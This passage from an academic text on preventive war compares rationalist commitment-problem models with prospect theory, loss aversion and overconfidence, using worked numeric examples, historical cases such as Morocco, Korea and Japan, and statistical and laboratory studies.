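The declining state holds the whole province, so its status quo and its extreme claim coincide. For the rising state they are as far apart as possible, which affects whether the two can agree. Suppose they could sign one enforceable settlement for both periods. If they are risk-neutral, they can agree on any share for the declining state between 110 and 130. If both instead measure from the status quo, the range becomes about 117 to 152, because the rising state sees any share as a gain and would settle for about 48 to avoid the gamble. Loss aversion then makes peace easier and gives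 the declining state better terms. If both measure from a claim to the whole province, the range shrinks to about 117 to 124. If they also weight probabilities, it disappears, because the declining state demands about 119 and the rising state about 93, which together exceed the 200 available.

In that last case, the states fight without private information or a commitment problem. Butler showed that bargaining can fail in this way, and *Cognitive Biases are Critical in Conflict Bargaining* (Maresca 2025) identifies which parts of prospect theory cause the failure. When each side regards the whole prize as its due, the loss weight alone cannot remove the bargaining range, but either the curvature of the value function or probability weighting can. If the prize is worth 1 and war costs each side 0.1, then with an exponent of 0.83, a loss weight of 1.5 and moderate probability weighting, no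 settlement is possible when each side's chance of victory is between about one third and two thirds.

In one of Maresca's examples, a settlement exists when one side has a 0.1 chance of winning, but not once its chance has risen to 0.4. War would then break out after the power shift, when the two sides are more evenly matched, whereas a preventive war comes before it. Maresca suggests that changing the parties' reference points may sometimes do more for peace than sharing information. Maresca also concedes that the result is less surprising than it looks, because two risk-acceptant states could fight much the same war without prospect theory. Where curvature causes the war, Powell's objection about drawing lots also applies.

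Movsisyan's doctoral dissertation, *The Second-Order Impact of Relative Power on Outcomes of Crisis Bargaining* (2021), adds loss aversion to Fearon's 1996 model, in which one state takes another's territory slice by slice and, in some versions, leaves it with almost nothing. Fearon assumed that neither side likes risk, but Movsisyan doubts that a state that can foresee its own elimination would stay so cautious. In the revised model, the side that expects to gain from the current division avoids risk, while the side that expects to lose accepts risk.

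If the two attitudes are equally strong, the bargaining range moves in the defender's favour. In one of Movsisyan's illustrations, the possible settlements give the challenger between 50 and 60 percent of the territory when both sides are risk-neutral, but only 25 to 37 percent when the challenger is risk-averse and the defender risk-acceptant. Bargaining fails when the defender's displeasure at a concession exceeds the challenger's pleasure by more than

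(*c*₁ + *c*₂)(1 − δ),

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of war. If each side's cost is a tenth of a period's yield and δ is 0.9, the limit is only 0.02.

This probably overstates the danger. Movsisyan attributes the excess displeasure to the extra weight people put on losses, but applies it only to the concession and keeps Fearon's value for war. Defeat would be a larger loss, and applying the weight to both cancels it out in the example. Movsisyan also assumes that the side expecting losses is more patient, since experiments find that people discount future losses less than future gains. That would make the defender less willing to concede. However, the formula for this effect uses the defender's discount factor to value war for the challenger, which makes war look better to an impatient challenger than it would be.

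The formal models differ on which side would start a war. *Conflict Onset and Intensity* models a winner-take-all contest with reference-dependent preferences, in which only the disadvantaged side declares war. The advantaged side then spends more on the fighting because it has more to lose than to win. But in Copeland's theory, the most likely attacker is a state that is still ahead. The two accounts are compatible only if that state's leaders already feel disadvantaged by a decline that has yet to happen.

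Laboratory evidence supports the idea that people escalate when they are behind. In Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti's *Prospect theory, fairness, and the escalation of conflict at negotiation impasse* (2019), pairs of people negotiated. If they reached an impasse, the disadvantaged one decided whether to escalate. Escalation cost both of them and left the winner to chance. People escalated more often when the outcomes were riskier, as the researchers' model predicted. In that model, though, people feel a loss when they have less than the other party, which is different from having less than they used to.

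### Taliaferro's balance-of-risk theory

In *Balancing Risks*, Taliaferro (2004) asks why great powers take serious risks, sometimes including war with one another, over distant regions that pose no direct threat to them. His answer, which he calls balance-of-risk theory, combines prospect theory with defensive realism, the view that states mainly seek security and that expansion usually makes them less secure.

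In this explanation, leaders' view of their state's relative power, and of how it is changing, shapes the position they expect the state to hold. That expectation becomes their reference point. If events threaten to leave the state below it in power, status or prestige, leaders see themselves as facing a loss and choose riskier policies. When an intervention goes badly, they persist because withdrawing would mean accepting the loss. Taliaferro adds that they may take risks against other great powers to keep a failing intervention going.

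Leaders in Copeland's theory care only about survival, but those in Taliaferro's may commit resources for the sake of prestige in a place that matters little to their security, and may continue after the policy has failed. If this behaviour were common, it would be evidence against Copeland's theory.

### Morocco and Korea

Taliaferro's German cases are the crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911. In 1904 Britain, without consulting Germany, accepted French predominance in Morocco as part of a wider colonial agreement. Kaiser Wilhelm II landed at Tangier in March 1905 and declared his support for Moroccan independence, and his government demanded an international conference. The French foreign minister resigned amid fears of war, but the conference left Germany almost isolated. In 1911, after French troops had occupied Fez, Germany sent a gunboat to Agadir and demanded compensation. Britain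 backed France, and Germany accepted French control of Morocco in return for part of the French Congo.

Taliaferro attributes the initiation and escalation of the Moroccan crises of 1905 and 1911 to German leaders' refusal to accept a loss. Germany's material interests in Morocco were small, so they do not easily explain the risks its leaders took. But Russia's weakness offers another explanation for the 1905 crisis. Russia, France's ally, was losing its war with Japan and could have given France little help. Even a German leader with no aversion to losses might have thought it a good moment to frighten France and break up its new understanding with Britain. Germany had no such advantage in 1911, when Russia was recovering, so the second crisis is better evidence for loss aversion. Even then, Germany's demand for territory could have been an attempt to profit from a French move it could not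 stop.

Neither explanation easily accounts for Germany's decision not to attack in 1905. German officers knew that their odds in a war with France and Russia were better then than they would be later. Germany took a risk over Tangier that year but declined the much larger risk of war. Perhaps its leaders did not yet see the coming loss of power as large or certain enough to justify war, but showing this would require evidence from the time.

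Taliaferro applies the theory to the United States in Korea between 1950 and 1952. In January 1950 Secretary of State Dean Acheson described an American defence perimeter that left out South Korea. Yet when North Korea invaded in June, President Truman sent troops within days. The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949, and the Communists had won the civil war in China the same year. A leader who compared America's position with what it had been before those events would have seen South Korea's fall as a further loss, regardless of the country's own value.

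By early October the American-led forces had recovered the South. They then crossed the 38th parallel, the old border, to unify Korea, and the Chinese army drove them back. If the prewar border was the reference point, they had already reversed the loss and Truman was taking a risk for a gain, a situation in which prospect theory predicts caution. Loss aversion can explain the advance only if American leaders were still comparing their position with the one they held before 1949. After the Chinese intervention they faced a clear loss, yet Truman refused to widen the war to China as General Douglas MacArthur wanted. The United States fought on near the old border, with heavy casualties, while armistice talks continued through 1952. The long fight fits Taliaferro's account of persistence. The refusal to escalate fits both Levy's warning about catastrophic losses and an ordinary calculation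 about the danger of a wider war.

Taliaferro's other main case is Japan, where the refusal to accept past sacrifices as wasted is easier to document. Leaders took the risk in all these cases, so the cases, like Copeland's wars, cannot show how often leaders who see a loss accept it.

### What loss aversion adds

A shift in power alone can explain why a declining state runs large risks when the stakes are high. Loss aversion adds three predictions that do not follow from the shift alone. Leaders may run large risks even when the stakes are low, two leaders facing the same power trend may choose differently, and, as Jervis argued, leaders risk more to keep something than to gain it. A rational concern for reputation can also explain the first, since a remote place can be worth fighting for if leaders expect rivals to draw conclusions from a retreat.

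The formula does not always predict that leaders will persist after a loss. Suppose the leader under the mild decline has already lost 50 that even victory could not recover, and still measures from where he stood before. Peace at the fixed offer of 115 is now a loss of 135, and war means a loss of 60 or 260. Before the loss weight is applied, peace has a value of −74.9 and war −75.4, so he chooses peace, though he would have fought without the earlier loss. The value function is almost straight far below the reference point, so a leader with large, unrecoverable losses behaves almost as if he were risk-neutral. The formula predicts persistence when escalation might still return people to, or close to, where they started. A historian who wants to explain a failing intervention by loss aversion should therefore look for evidence that leaders believed they could still recover what they had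 lost.

The reference point also has to come from evidence that does not depend on the outcome. With the offer fixed at 115, the leader in the example fights only if his reference point is between about 175 and 225. Taliaferro's theory ties the reference point to leaders' expectations about power, which researchers could in principle document in advance. But if expectations always kept pace with the power trend, leaders would accept the decline as it happened, and the theory would add little to a realist one. Its distinctive predictions therefore depend on expectations lagging behind the trend.

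Movsisyan avoids the problem by always using the existing division of territory. An observer can establish that before a crisis, but the rule leaves out leaders who want to recover something their state lost long ago. In a book on Asian security, the political scientist Kai He combines prospect theory with another version of realism, one that includes domestic politics. According to a review in Insight Turkey, the book treats leaders as facing losses when they have a "deficit of political legitimacy", meaning a serious challenge to them at home or abroad. Protests, elections and diplomatic defeats are on record before a leader decides, so an observer could apply this test in advance. But a leader about to lose office may have a rational reason to gamble, because he has his own survival threshold, so a correct prediction would not show that loss aversion was the cause.

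A stricter test would take the reference point from documents written before the crisis and keep it for every later decision in the same case. For the Truman administration, the same reference point would apply to the intervention in June 1950, the advance in October and the refusal to attack China in 1951. If it is the prewar border, loss aversion fits the intervention but not the advance. If it is the position before 1949, loss aversion fits both, but it fits the refusal to attack China only with the exception for catastrophic losses.

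## Overconfidence as a rival psychological explanation

In the calculations so far, every leader knows that the declining state's chance of winning a war now is 0.6, and leaders differ only in how they value the outcomes. But a leader with no unusual attitude to risk may also start a war because he is overconfident, meaning that he overestimates his chance of winning or underestimates the cost of the war.

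Suppose a risk-neutral leader facing the mild decline believes that his chance now is 0.65. He values the war at

0.65 × 200 − 10 = 120,

so he refuses a peace worth 115. The war is really worth 110, and he gives up 5 on average without knowing it. Any overestimate above 0.025 would lead to the same decision.

This leader is wrong only about the present. If he also overrates next period's chance by 0.05, he expects a war in that period to be worth 0.3 × 100 − 10 = 20, and he values waiting and fighting now equally, at 120. An error about the cost of war cancels out if it applies to both periods. A leader who always overrates his army is therefore less prone to preventive war than one who overrates a passing advantage, such as a new war plan or a rival's temporary disorder.

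### Positive illusions

The political scientist Dominic Johnson argued in a 2004 book that leaders' "positive illusions" help to cause wars. Psychologists use the term for three tendencies described in *Hawkish Biases*: people overrate their own abilities, exaggerate their control over events, and expect good outcomes for themselves more often than for others. In one survey, 94 percent of university professors thought they taught better than the average at their institution. Founders of small businesses typically put their chance of success at 80 percent or more, but only about a third succeeded.

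Johnson's explanation is evolutionary. Biologists have suggested that overconfidence once helped people by raising their morale, bluffing opponents and attracting allies, but that it misleads leaders who now command mass armies from far away. Overconfidence might still help in some conditions. *Fortune Favours the Bold* simulates competing states. When states attack only if they see an overwhelming advantage, those that judge their strength accurately pass up many wars they would probably win. Overconfident states therefore have an edge, although the simulation does not show that real states acquired their beliefs this way.

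To test the link between overconfidence and aggression, Johnson, Rose McDermott and others ran a war game in 2006 with paid volunteers from around Cambridge, Massachusetts. Before playing, the volunteers ranked themselves against the other players. In each of six rounds they chose to negotiate, threaten, fight, surrender or do nothing, and divided their country's wealth between the military, infrastructure and cash reserves. They could earn a bonus for winning, which had no single best strategy. Players were generally too optimistic, and those who attacked without provocation were especially likely to be overconfident. The effect was statistically significant only for men.

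Players in a game may attack simply because attacking is part of the game. In *Dead Certain*, Johnson, McDermott and colleagues (2012) therefore gave 130 men at the University of California, Santa Barbara, three realistic crises to resolve as president of the United States: a hijacked airliner, a Taliban resurgence in Afghanistan, and a possible coup against a socialist leader in Latin America. Each man chose to concede, negotiate or attack (scored 1, 2 and 3) and rated from 0 to 10 how likely his choice was to succeed. Men who were more confident in their choices chose more aggressive policies overall, as did conservatives and men who favoured using force against Iraq and Iran.

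The second experiment could measure confidence but not overconfidence, because nobody knows whether an invented policy would have worked. Its result also fits a rational calculation, in which people choose to attack when they expect to succeed. And each man rated his policy after choosing it, so choosing an attack may have made him more confident in it.

Experience does not seem to remove the bias. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) found overconfidence among about 2,000 national security officials, although two minutes of training significantly reduced it. These officials were too sure of their judgments in general, which is different from expecting to win. The same bias can make an official too sure that a war would fail, which discourages war.

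### Confidence after the decision

A leader may become overconfident only after choosing war. *The Rubicon Theory of War* (Johnson and Tierney, 2011) applies a psychological model in which people weigh their options fairly openly until they decide, then switch to an "implemental" mind-set. In this mind-set, they look for ways to carry out the decision, discount evidence against it and overrate their control over events. Johnson and Tierney conclude that leaders who feel committed to war become overconfident, make overambitious plans and consider fewer settlements.

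On this account, overconfidence would explain why leaders did not reconsider war when the rival made a better offer or new intelligence arrived, but it may not explain why they first turned to war.

### Biases that favour hawks

Kahneman and Renshon claim that nearly all the biases psychologists have recently found make a hawk's advice more persuasive than it deserves to be. Besides positive illusions, loss aversion and risk-seeking in losses, *Hawkish Biases* lists four others. Each can make peace look worse to a declining state, even if its leader judges the military odds correctly:

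- The fundamental attribution error is the tendency to explain other people's behaviour by their character and to neglect their situation. In a classic experiment, people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and inferred the writers' real opinions from them, even when told that the writers had been assigned a side. A leader who makes this error takes a rival's rearmament as proof of hostility and its concessions as forced.
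- The illusion of transparency leads people to overestimate how easily others can read their motives. A rising state with no hostile plans may assume its rival knows this, and do nothing to reassure it.
- Pseudo-certainty leads people to treat a possible future conflict as if it were certain, and so to refuse any concession that might help the opponent in it.
- Reactive devaluation leads people to think less of an offer because an adversary made it.

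The last of these could cause a war in the province example. A risk-neutral leader facing the mild decline expects 15 from the rival next period. If he values that at less than 10 because it comes from the rival, peace is worth less than 110 to him and he fights.

The attribution error can lead to war by making leaders fear a later attack. In Copeland's theory, leaders who expect such an attack have more reason to fight now, so leaders who misread a cautious rival as aggressive could start a war without overrating their own army.

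The claim that the biases all favour hawks is too strong when applied to decisions to start a war, because strict loss aversion keeps a leader at peace once he has accepted decline. Kahneman and Renshon accept that leaders can be too optimistic about negotiations, and that nobody can prove a bias caused a particular decision. They offer their list of biases as hypotheses for historians to check against what leaders believed and feared at the time. Leaders who are suspicious of an adversary can also be right, and Kahneman and Renshon suggest that more European politicians should have blamed Hitler's character for his actions in the 1930s.

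### Mutual optimism

Kahneman and Renshon, citing Johnson's book, say that wars generally occur when the rivals' estimates of their own chances of winning add up to more than 100 percent, which is called mutual optimism. Because war is costly, the sum has to be higher still to rule out every settlement. In the province example, some settlement would satisfy both states unless their estimates added up to more than 110 percent.

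The leader who estimates a 0.65 chance of winning does not reach that limit. If the rising state correctly puts its own chance at 0.4, the estimates add up to 1.05, and both states would prefer any enforceable settlement that gave the declining state between 120 and 130. They fight because the rising state cannot commit to such terms. A small misjudgment is dangerous here because the commitment problem has already ruled out most of the settlements that could have prevented war.

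Rationalists explain mutual optimism by private information. Each government knows things about its own troops, plans and allies that the other does not, so both can reasonably be optimistic. Fey and Ramsay (2007), in *Mutual Optimism and War*, argue that mutual optimism cannot cause a war between rational leaders, and illustrate the argument with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own number. If both agree to play, the higher number wins 1 from the lower, and each player pays a small fee. If either declines, neither pays anything.

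A naive player agrees to play with a 4, 5 or 6. But Alice can work out that Bob will refuse with anything lower than a 4, so if he agrees, her own 4 can at best tie and she should refuse. Bob reasons in the same way. Now a willing opponent must have a 5 or a 6, which makes a 5 a bad number too. Only a 6 is left, and two players who both have a 6 will tie and lose their fees, so neither should ever play. Likewise, a rational leader should take a rival's willingness to fight as evidence that the rival is strong.

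Their general proof assumes that the two leaders would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information, that both can see a war is coming, and that either can choose a settlement instead. The result still holds under some kinds of irrationality, such as when leaders ignore unpleasant news or fail to notice what the absence of news implies. But it can fail if leaders begin with different beliefs that do not come from different information, as when a leader simply assumes that his soldiers are better than the enemy's. The proof therefore does not rule out Johnson's kind of overconfidence.

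Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War*, object that the proof assumes that one state can impose peace on another that would rather fight. In their own model, one state makes an offer without knowing whether its opponent is strong or weak. Suppose the prize is 100, war costs each side 10, and the opponent would win with a probability of 0.6 if strong and 0.4 if weak. A strong opponent will accept no less than 50, and a weak one no less than 30. Offering 50 guarantees peace and leaves the proposer with 50. Offering 30 leaves it with 70 if the opponent is weak, but leads to a war worth 30 to the proposer if the opponent is strong. The proposer makes the lower offer if it thinks the chance of a strong opponent is below one half, and war follows if the opponent is strong.

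So war occurs only when the proposer is optimistic and the opponent has good reason to be. Neither has made a mistake, since the proposer knowingly risked war to get better terms. Fey and Ramsay had argued that once its offer was refused, the proposer would know its opponent was strong and would want to make a better one. Slantchev and Tarar answer that a state that can always stop a war by continuing to talk never needs to concede anything.

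For preventive war, this answer is persuasive. A declining state can attack without its rival's consent, and the rival gains strength while the talks continue. However, only one state in Slantchev and Tarar's model is uncertain. The other knows the actual balance, so calling it optimistic just means it is strong. Fey and Ramsay (2011) replied in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* that in models where either side can choose to fight, mutual optimism is neither always necessary nor always sufficient for war. In another paper, they find that wars can start even when both sides are pessimistic about their chances. Private information can therefore contribute to a war between rational states, but a historian cannot infer mutual optimism from the fact that they fought.

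### Good odds and bad odds in the record

Overconfidence and loss aversion should produce different written records. An overconfident leader records good odds and argues that the war is worth fighting, whereas a leader who gambles to avoid a loss records odds that do not justify the war and fights anyway. Nagano's gloomy forecasts in 1941 fit loss aversion, while the short war that many Germans are said to have expected in 1914 and American hopes for post-war Iraq in 2003 fit overconfidence.

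A leader who thought his odds were good was not necessarily overconfident, because he may have been right. The historian also has to show that the leader had reason to doubt his estimate, for example because his own intelligence staff doubted it. Kahneman and Renshon suggest comparing the leader's judgment with that of a knowledgeable but uninvolved observer. They warn that hindsight makes any lost war look like a misjudgment.

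Accepting bad odds does not prove loss aversion either, since a risk-neutral leader will do so if peace is bad enough. Weber (2025), in *What Drives War?*, reports that Tierney now thinks resignation often drives leaders to war more than overconfidence does. In his view, many leaders who choose war feel they are losing control of events and have no alternative. This is consistent with his earlier work with Johnson if leaders are fatalistic when they decide and become confident afterwards. A memorandum written before the decision would then contain worse odds than a later one, even if the military balance had not changed.

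### When a leader is both

Loss aversion and overconfidence can affect the same leader. The table compares four leaders of the declining state, assuming that the state's later chance of victory is 0.25 and that the rival can raise the value of peace above 115 by making an immediate concession. The two overconfident leaders overrate only their present chance of victory.

| Leader | Chance of victory he believes in | Peace he needs | Offer of 115 | Offer of 118 | Offer of 125 |
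|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral, accurate | 0.6 | 110 | Peace | Peace | Peace |
| Measures losses from 200, accurate | 0.6 | 117 | War | Peace | Peace |
| Risk-neutral, overconfident | 0.65 | 120 | War | War | Peace |
| Measures losses from 200, overconfident | 0.65 | 127 | War | War | War |

The effects of risk-seeking and overconfidence are roughly additive. Risk-seeking in losses raises the concession needed to keep the peace by about 7, and overestimating the probability of victory by 0.05 raises it by 10. An error of that size is plausible, because governments can rarely estimate their chances of victory to within five percentage points.

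If a leader has accepted the decline and measures gains and losses from 115, strict loss aversion makes him less willing to fight, which works against overconfidence. He fights only if he puts his chance of victory at about 0.78 or higher, compared with 0.625 for a risk-neutral leader. Overconfidence can therefore explain why such a leader would go to war, which risk-seeking in losses cannot, but only if he greatly overestimates his chance of victory.

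If Johnson and Tierney are right, a leader may also move down the table during a crisis. Suppose he measures losses from 200, judges the odds correctly and decides to fight because peace is worth only 115. Before the decision, he would have accepted an offer of 118. Once he feels committed and believes his chance of winning is 0.65, he would reject even 125. A historian who read only the later documents would find optimistic estimates of the odds and attribute the war to overconfidence, although the leader first chose war to avoid a loss.

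## What evidence could tell the theories apart

Levy sums up the logic of prevention as "better now than later". A leader who uses these words may have calculated that his odds are getting worse, but he may also be gambling to avoid a loss or overrating the army he has today. When two theories predict the same behaviour, observing that behaviour cannot show which theory is right. Social scientists call this problem observational equivalence.

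The decision to fight is often no better as evidence than what leaders say. In the province example with a fixed offer, a risk-neutral leader and one who measures losses from 200 choose differently only if they expect the state's later chance of victory to be between 0.2 and about 0.27, and no general staff can forecast that precisely. Peace is not much better as evidence, because a leader who has accepted a steep decline keeps the peace where a risk-neutral leader would fight, but so does a leader who is simply cautious.

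A useful test therefore needs evidence that the theories predict differently. The loss aversion column in the table below describes a leader who has not accepted the state's decline.

| Evidence | Copeland's theory | Commitment models | Loss aversion | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the war | At or soon after the peak of power, once leaders expect a deep decline | Before a large shift in power, wherever the state stands relative to its peak | Possibly late, after losses that leaders have felt and not accepted | When victory looks likely, whatever the trend |
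| Odds recorded before the war | Good now, worse later | Any odds that make war worth more than the best believable offer | Too poor to justify the war on average | Better than the state's own experts would give |
| Response to concessions | Peace if they slow the decline or make a later attack less likely | Peace if the rival gives up enough now or limits its own growth; bare promises have no effect | Peace, but only for more than a calculating leader would need | Peace, but only for an offer that matches the inflated odds |
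| Same stakes in different words | No change | No change | The choice may reverse | No change, unless the wording alters the estimate of the odds |
| Setbacks in the war | Fight on if that improves the chance of survival | Fight on while the rival could still exploit its rise after a settlement | Fight on while leaders think they can recover what they lost | Fight on until defeats correct the estimate |

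Only a government's response to the wording of an offer clearly separates one theory from the others. Historians rarely find a clean case, because a new description of an offer usually comes with new terms or new intelligence. The closest case would be a government that receives the same offer before and after an adviser persuades it to see its position differently.

A leader's reason for ending a war is better evidence than his response to setbacks, since a leader of any type may fight on after a defeat. An overconfident leader should stop when defeats have lowered his estimate of his chances of winning, whereas one who gambles to avoid a loss should stop when he no longer believes he can get back to where he started. A calculating leader who feared his rival's later demands could stop as soon as the war had weakened the rival enough.

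### Timing

An extension of the province example shows how the predictions about timing differ. The province now yields 100 a year for three years. The declining state's chance of winning a war is 0.6 in the first year, 0.58 in the second and 0.1 in the third. The rival makes no demands until the third year, when it is strong enough to take everything. A war still costs 10.

| Course | Average value | Value to a leader who measures losses from 300, before the loss weight |
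|---|---|---|
| Attack in the first year | 0.6 × 300 − 10 = 170 | −66.8 |
| Keep the first year's yield, then attack | 100 + 0.58 × 200 − 10 = 206 | −50.8 |
| Never fight | 200 | −57.5 |

A risk-neutral leader attacks in the second year, after the peak and just before the sudden drop. Leaders in Copeland's theory care only about survival, so the first year's revenue does not affect their decision. Once convinced that they must fight, they attack at the peak, when their chance of winning is 0.6.

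The leader who measures losses from 300 also attacks in the second year, so timing up to then cannot distinguish him from the risk-neutral leader. He reaches the third year at peace only if he did not foresee the drop. The rival then demands the province. A war would be worth 0.1 × 100 − 10 = 0, so a risk-neutral leader has nothing to gain from fighting. A leader who still regards that year's 100 as his own fights, because he values surrender at −57.5 and war at −57.1. He would accept an offer of about 1 instead of fighting, or about 14 if he also overweights small probabilities.

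A leader's choice to pass up war at good odds and later fight at poor ones is strong evidence for loss aversion only if nothing else changed in between. A rationalist can answer that the leader learned late that the decline was permanent, as in Bas and Coe's model, where a state waits until its rival's breakthrough seems imminent. The prospects under peace may also have become much worse, which would make poor odds worth taking.

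Commitment models do not give the peak of a state's power any special importance. Powell finds the same mechanism in bargaining over places that affect future strength, such as the Golan Heights in 1967, so a state might fight before a sudden shift without having been in long decline. Equality between two states is not special either in Kim and Morrow's model of power shifts between rational states. In that model, a predictable shift should have the same effect on demands for change whether it takes the rising state to 70, 100 or 130 percent of its rival's capabilities.

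Testing the theories requires a date for the peak of a state's relative power, and scholars can often defend several. Levy notes that leaders have feared different kinds of power. Germany in 1914 worried most about the forces Russia would have by 1917, while Japan in 1941 worried about its own shortages of resources and about American industry. In the mid-1930s France feared the German army and Britain the German air force. If a state's army is strongest relative to its rival's in one year and its industry four years later, a war halfway between comes after the military peak and before the economic one. A scholar who chooses the measure afterward can make the war fit either prediction.

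The test fails if the historian infers leaders' expectations from the war itself, because every attack then confirms the theory. Leaders' explanations after the war are little better as evidence, because a government that started a war has a strong motive to say that waiting would have been worse. The historian has to date the peak of the state's power from figures that leaders had at the time, and then ask why they did not attack in other years when the same figures looked as favourable.

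### What the statistics show

Statistical studies can include declines that ended peacefully, which case studies of wars leave out. In *Investigating the Preventive Motive for War*, Lemke (2003) gave the motive a measurable definition, counted how often it was present when wars broke out, and estimated its effect on the probability of war between pairs of states. He found that it was frequently present but had no consistent effect on that probability. Both findings can be true because if a shift in power were under way before 40 percent of wars and also in 40 percent of peaceful years, it would be common before wars without making them more likely.

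Case studies that follow a state over a long period can also include peaceful declines. In *Strategies of Prevention*, Walker (2008) followed Britain from 1816 to 1914, and Russia and the United States from 1816 to the 1990s. He found that these states mostly preferred non-military responses to decline, such as containment or accommodation.

Other case selections make decline look far more dangerous. The political scientist Graham Allison examined 16 cases in which a rising power challenged a ruling one and found that 12 ended in war, as Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) report in *Preventive Wars*. His results need not conflict with Walker's, because Allison chose open challenges and Walker followed whole periods of decline. Neither gives the share of all expected declines that end in war. *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) also concludes that power shifts only sometimes led to war,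 and attributes the difference to regime type. It finds that declining authoritarian leaders preferred preventive war and that no democracy started one. Even if Levy is right that this goes too far, a researcher who ignores regime type could mistake its effects for those of leaders' attitudes to risk.

Lemke's result may also depend on how researchers measure a shift in power. Many use indices of armies, economies and populations from the Correlates of War project, a large historical database. Levy objects that these indices capture gradual growth but miss sudden changes, such as Russia's completion of the trans-Siberian railway or Iraq's nuclear programme. He recommends separate military, economic and demographic measures instead of a single index. *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) describes large and rapid economic shifts as "exceedingly rare", so a data set covering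 two centuries may contain few of the shifts that are most dangerous in commitment models.

*Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* (2015) uses a statistical model's forecasts of states' future power as a stand-in for what leaders expected. It finds that, in a pair of states, the higher one state's expected future chance of winning a war, the more likely the other was to start one against it. Unlike Lemke's study, this supports the idea that expected shifts in power matter.

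Evidence that leaders attack more often when their later chances are forecast to fall does not separate calculation from loss aversion, because a leader who measures losses from today's position also has more reason to attack as those chances fall. Such data also don't show overconfidence. The forecasts are a statistician's, not the leader's, so a leader who badly overrated his army looks the same as one who judged it correctly.

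*Preventive War and Sovereign Debt* (2022) extends Lemke's study of pairs of major powers between 1816 and 1992 and finds that higher interest on government debt makes war more likely, even though it also makes war more expensive. Its model implies that the most dangerous power shifts are improbable but extreme. Prospect theory could produce the same pattern, because people give small probabilities too much weight, so finding it in the historical record would not show which theory was right.

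Commitment models also imply that some of the evidence will be missing. If the threat of preventive war deters states from arming openly, as *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War* argues, the record contains neither the arming nor the war, and a statistical study finds no effect even though the threat worked. A defender of the theory can say this whenever the data don't support it, so this argument needs separate evidence, such as documents showing that a government abandoned a weapon because it feared attack.

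*Loss Aversion and Foreign Policy Resolve* found American officials more resolute in trade disputes when they were avoiding losses, which is some evidence on loss aversion. The disputes arose under Section 301, the provision of American trade law that allows the United States to retaliate against foreign trade practices. In that study, "preventive" describes any policy meant to avoid a loss, and the disputes did not have to involve a shift in power.

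Trade is a weak proxy for war for reasons besides its lower stakes. Firms about to lose an existing market may lobby harder than firms hoping to enter a new one, so officials could behave this way without being loss-averse themselves. The United States also started all the disputes, so the results provide no evidence about how officials of a weakening state behave.

### Laboratory tests of commitment problems

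Experimenters, unlike researchers studying historical cases, can fix the odds, the stakes and the value that decision-makers put on the future. Tingley, in *The Dark Side of the Future*, had students play Fearon's model for money. In each period one player offered the other a share of a prize worth 1, and the other could accept it or fight for permanent control at a cost of 0.2 to each. The offering player's chance of winning a fight rose from 0.3 in the first period to 0.7 afterwards, so the other player was in decline. After every period the game continued with probability 0.7 for one group of 36 students and 0.3 for another. Under Fearon's condition, the declining player should fight at once if the game is likely to continue and accept a good offer if it is not.

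In the second run of the experiment, players rejected 63 percent of first offers when the future was long and 51 percent when it was short. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 8 percent of the time. The evidence was stronger for offers of 0.7 or more. Players rejected 61 percent of these when the future was long and 35 percent when it was short. There was no such gap across all offers in the first run, so the players seem to have learned the logic by playing.

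Even the players with a short future rejected half of all offers, although the theory predicts no rejections. Part of the reason is that offers in that group averaged only 0.63, when a rational declining player would have needed 0.73 to accept.

Abbink and colleagues used a simpler game with students at Nanjing Audit University. In each of two stages the rising player offered the declining player a share of 10 tokens. If the declining player fought, the winner took all 20 tokens and each side paid a cost, normally 5. The declining player's chance of winning was 0.8 in the first stage and 0.3 in the second. Fighting in the first stage was therefore worth

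0.8 × 20 − 5 = 11,

while the rising player could hand over at most 10 before it became the stronger side. In a version with a smaller shift, the first-stage chance was 0.7, which made war worth 9, so an offer of 9 should have been enough. Other versions changed the cost of fighting, let players exchange messages, kept the same two players together for all 20 rounds, or made the rising player's offer for the second stage binding.

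| Version | Value of war in stage one | Prediction | Rounds with a preventive war | After a generous offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 9 | 7 | Peace | 26.8% | 7.8% |
| Smaller shift | 9 | Peace | 41.0% | 25.1% |
| Standard | 11 | War | 56.6% | 46.8% |
| Cost of 1 | 15 | War | 71.8% | 65.2% |
| Standard, with messages | 11 | War | 28.9% | 23.1% |
| Standard, same partner throughout | 11 | War | 37.4% | 32.5% |
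| Standard, with binding offers | 11 | Peace | 44.3% | 31.8% |

A generous offer means all 10 tokens in the first stage, or at least 11 over both stages when offers were binding.

Players fought more often when war was worth more, as commitment models predict. Declining players ignored the rising players' non-binding promises about the second stage, and they were right to, because the average second-stage offer in the standard version was about half a token. But raising the value of war from 9 to 11 increased the rate of war by only about 16 percentage points, whereas the models predict a jump from 0 to 100 percent.

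Binding offers reduced war less than they should have, partly because in 42.2 percent of rounds with binding offers the rising player offered less than the 11 tokens that the declining player could expect from war. Conversation reduced war more than binding offers did, although messages were not binding. Players often agreed on an equal split, either 5 tokens in each stage or 10 in the first and none in the second.

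Abbink and colleagues suggest that risk aversion or a sense of fairness may explain why so many players accepted 10 tokens when war was worth 11. Prospect theory can explain it too. For a player who measures from his position before the round, the offer is a gain of 10, and war is an 80 percent chance of gaining 15 and a 20 percent chance of losing 5. With Tversky and Kahneman's numbers, the offer has a value of 7.6 and war 6.8, so he accepts. For a player who thinks of all 20 tokens as his own, the offer is a loss of 10, and war is an 80 percent chance of losing 5 and a 20 percent chance of losing 25. Before the loss weight is applied, the offer has a value of −7.6 and war −6.7, so he fights. Prospect theory can therefore explain both accepting and rejecting the same offer, and the experiment did not vary the reference point to find out which one each player used.

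When war was worth only 9 tokens, players still refused an offer of all 10 a quarter of the time, and neither reference point explains why. Even a player whose reference point was all 20 tokens would settle for about 9.4. Ordinary overconfidence about the odds can't easily explain the refusals either, since the players knew their exact chances. Some may have misunderstood the game or wanted to punish their partner. A wish to punish would also explain why some declining players fought in the second stage, when war was worth 1 token and they had always been offered at least 3.

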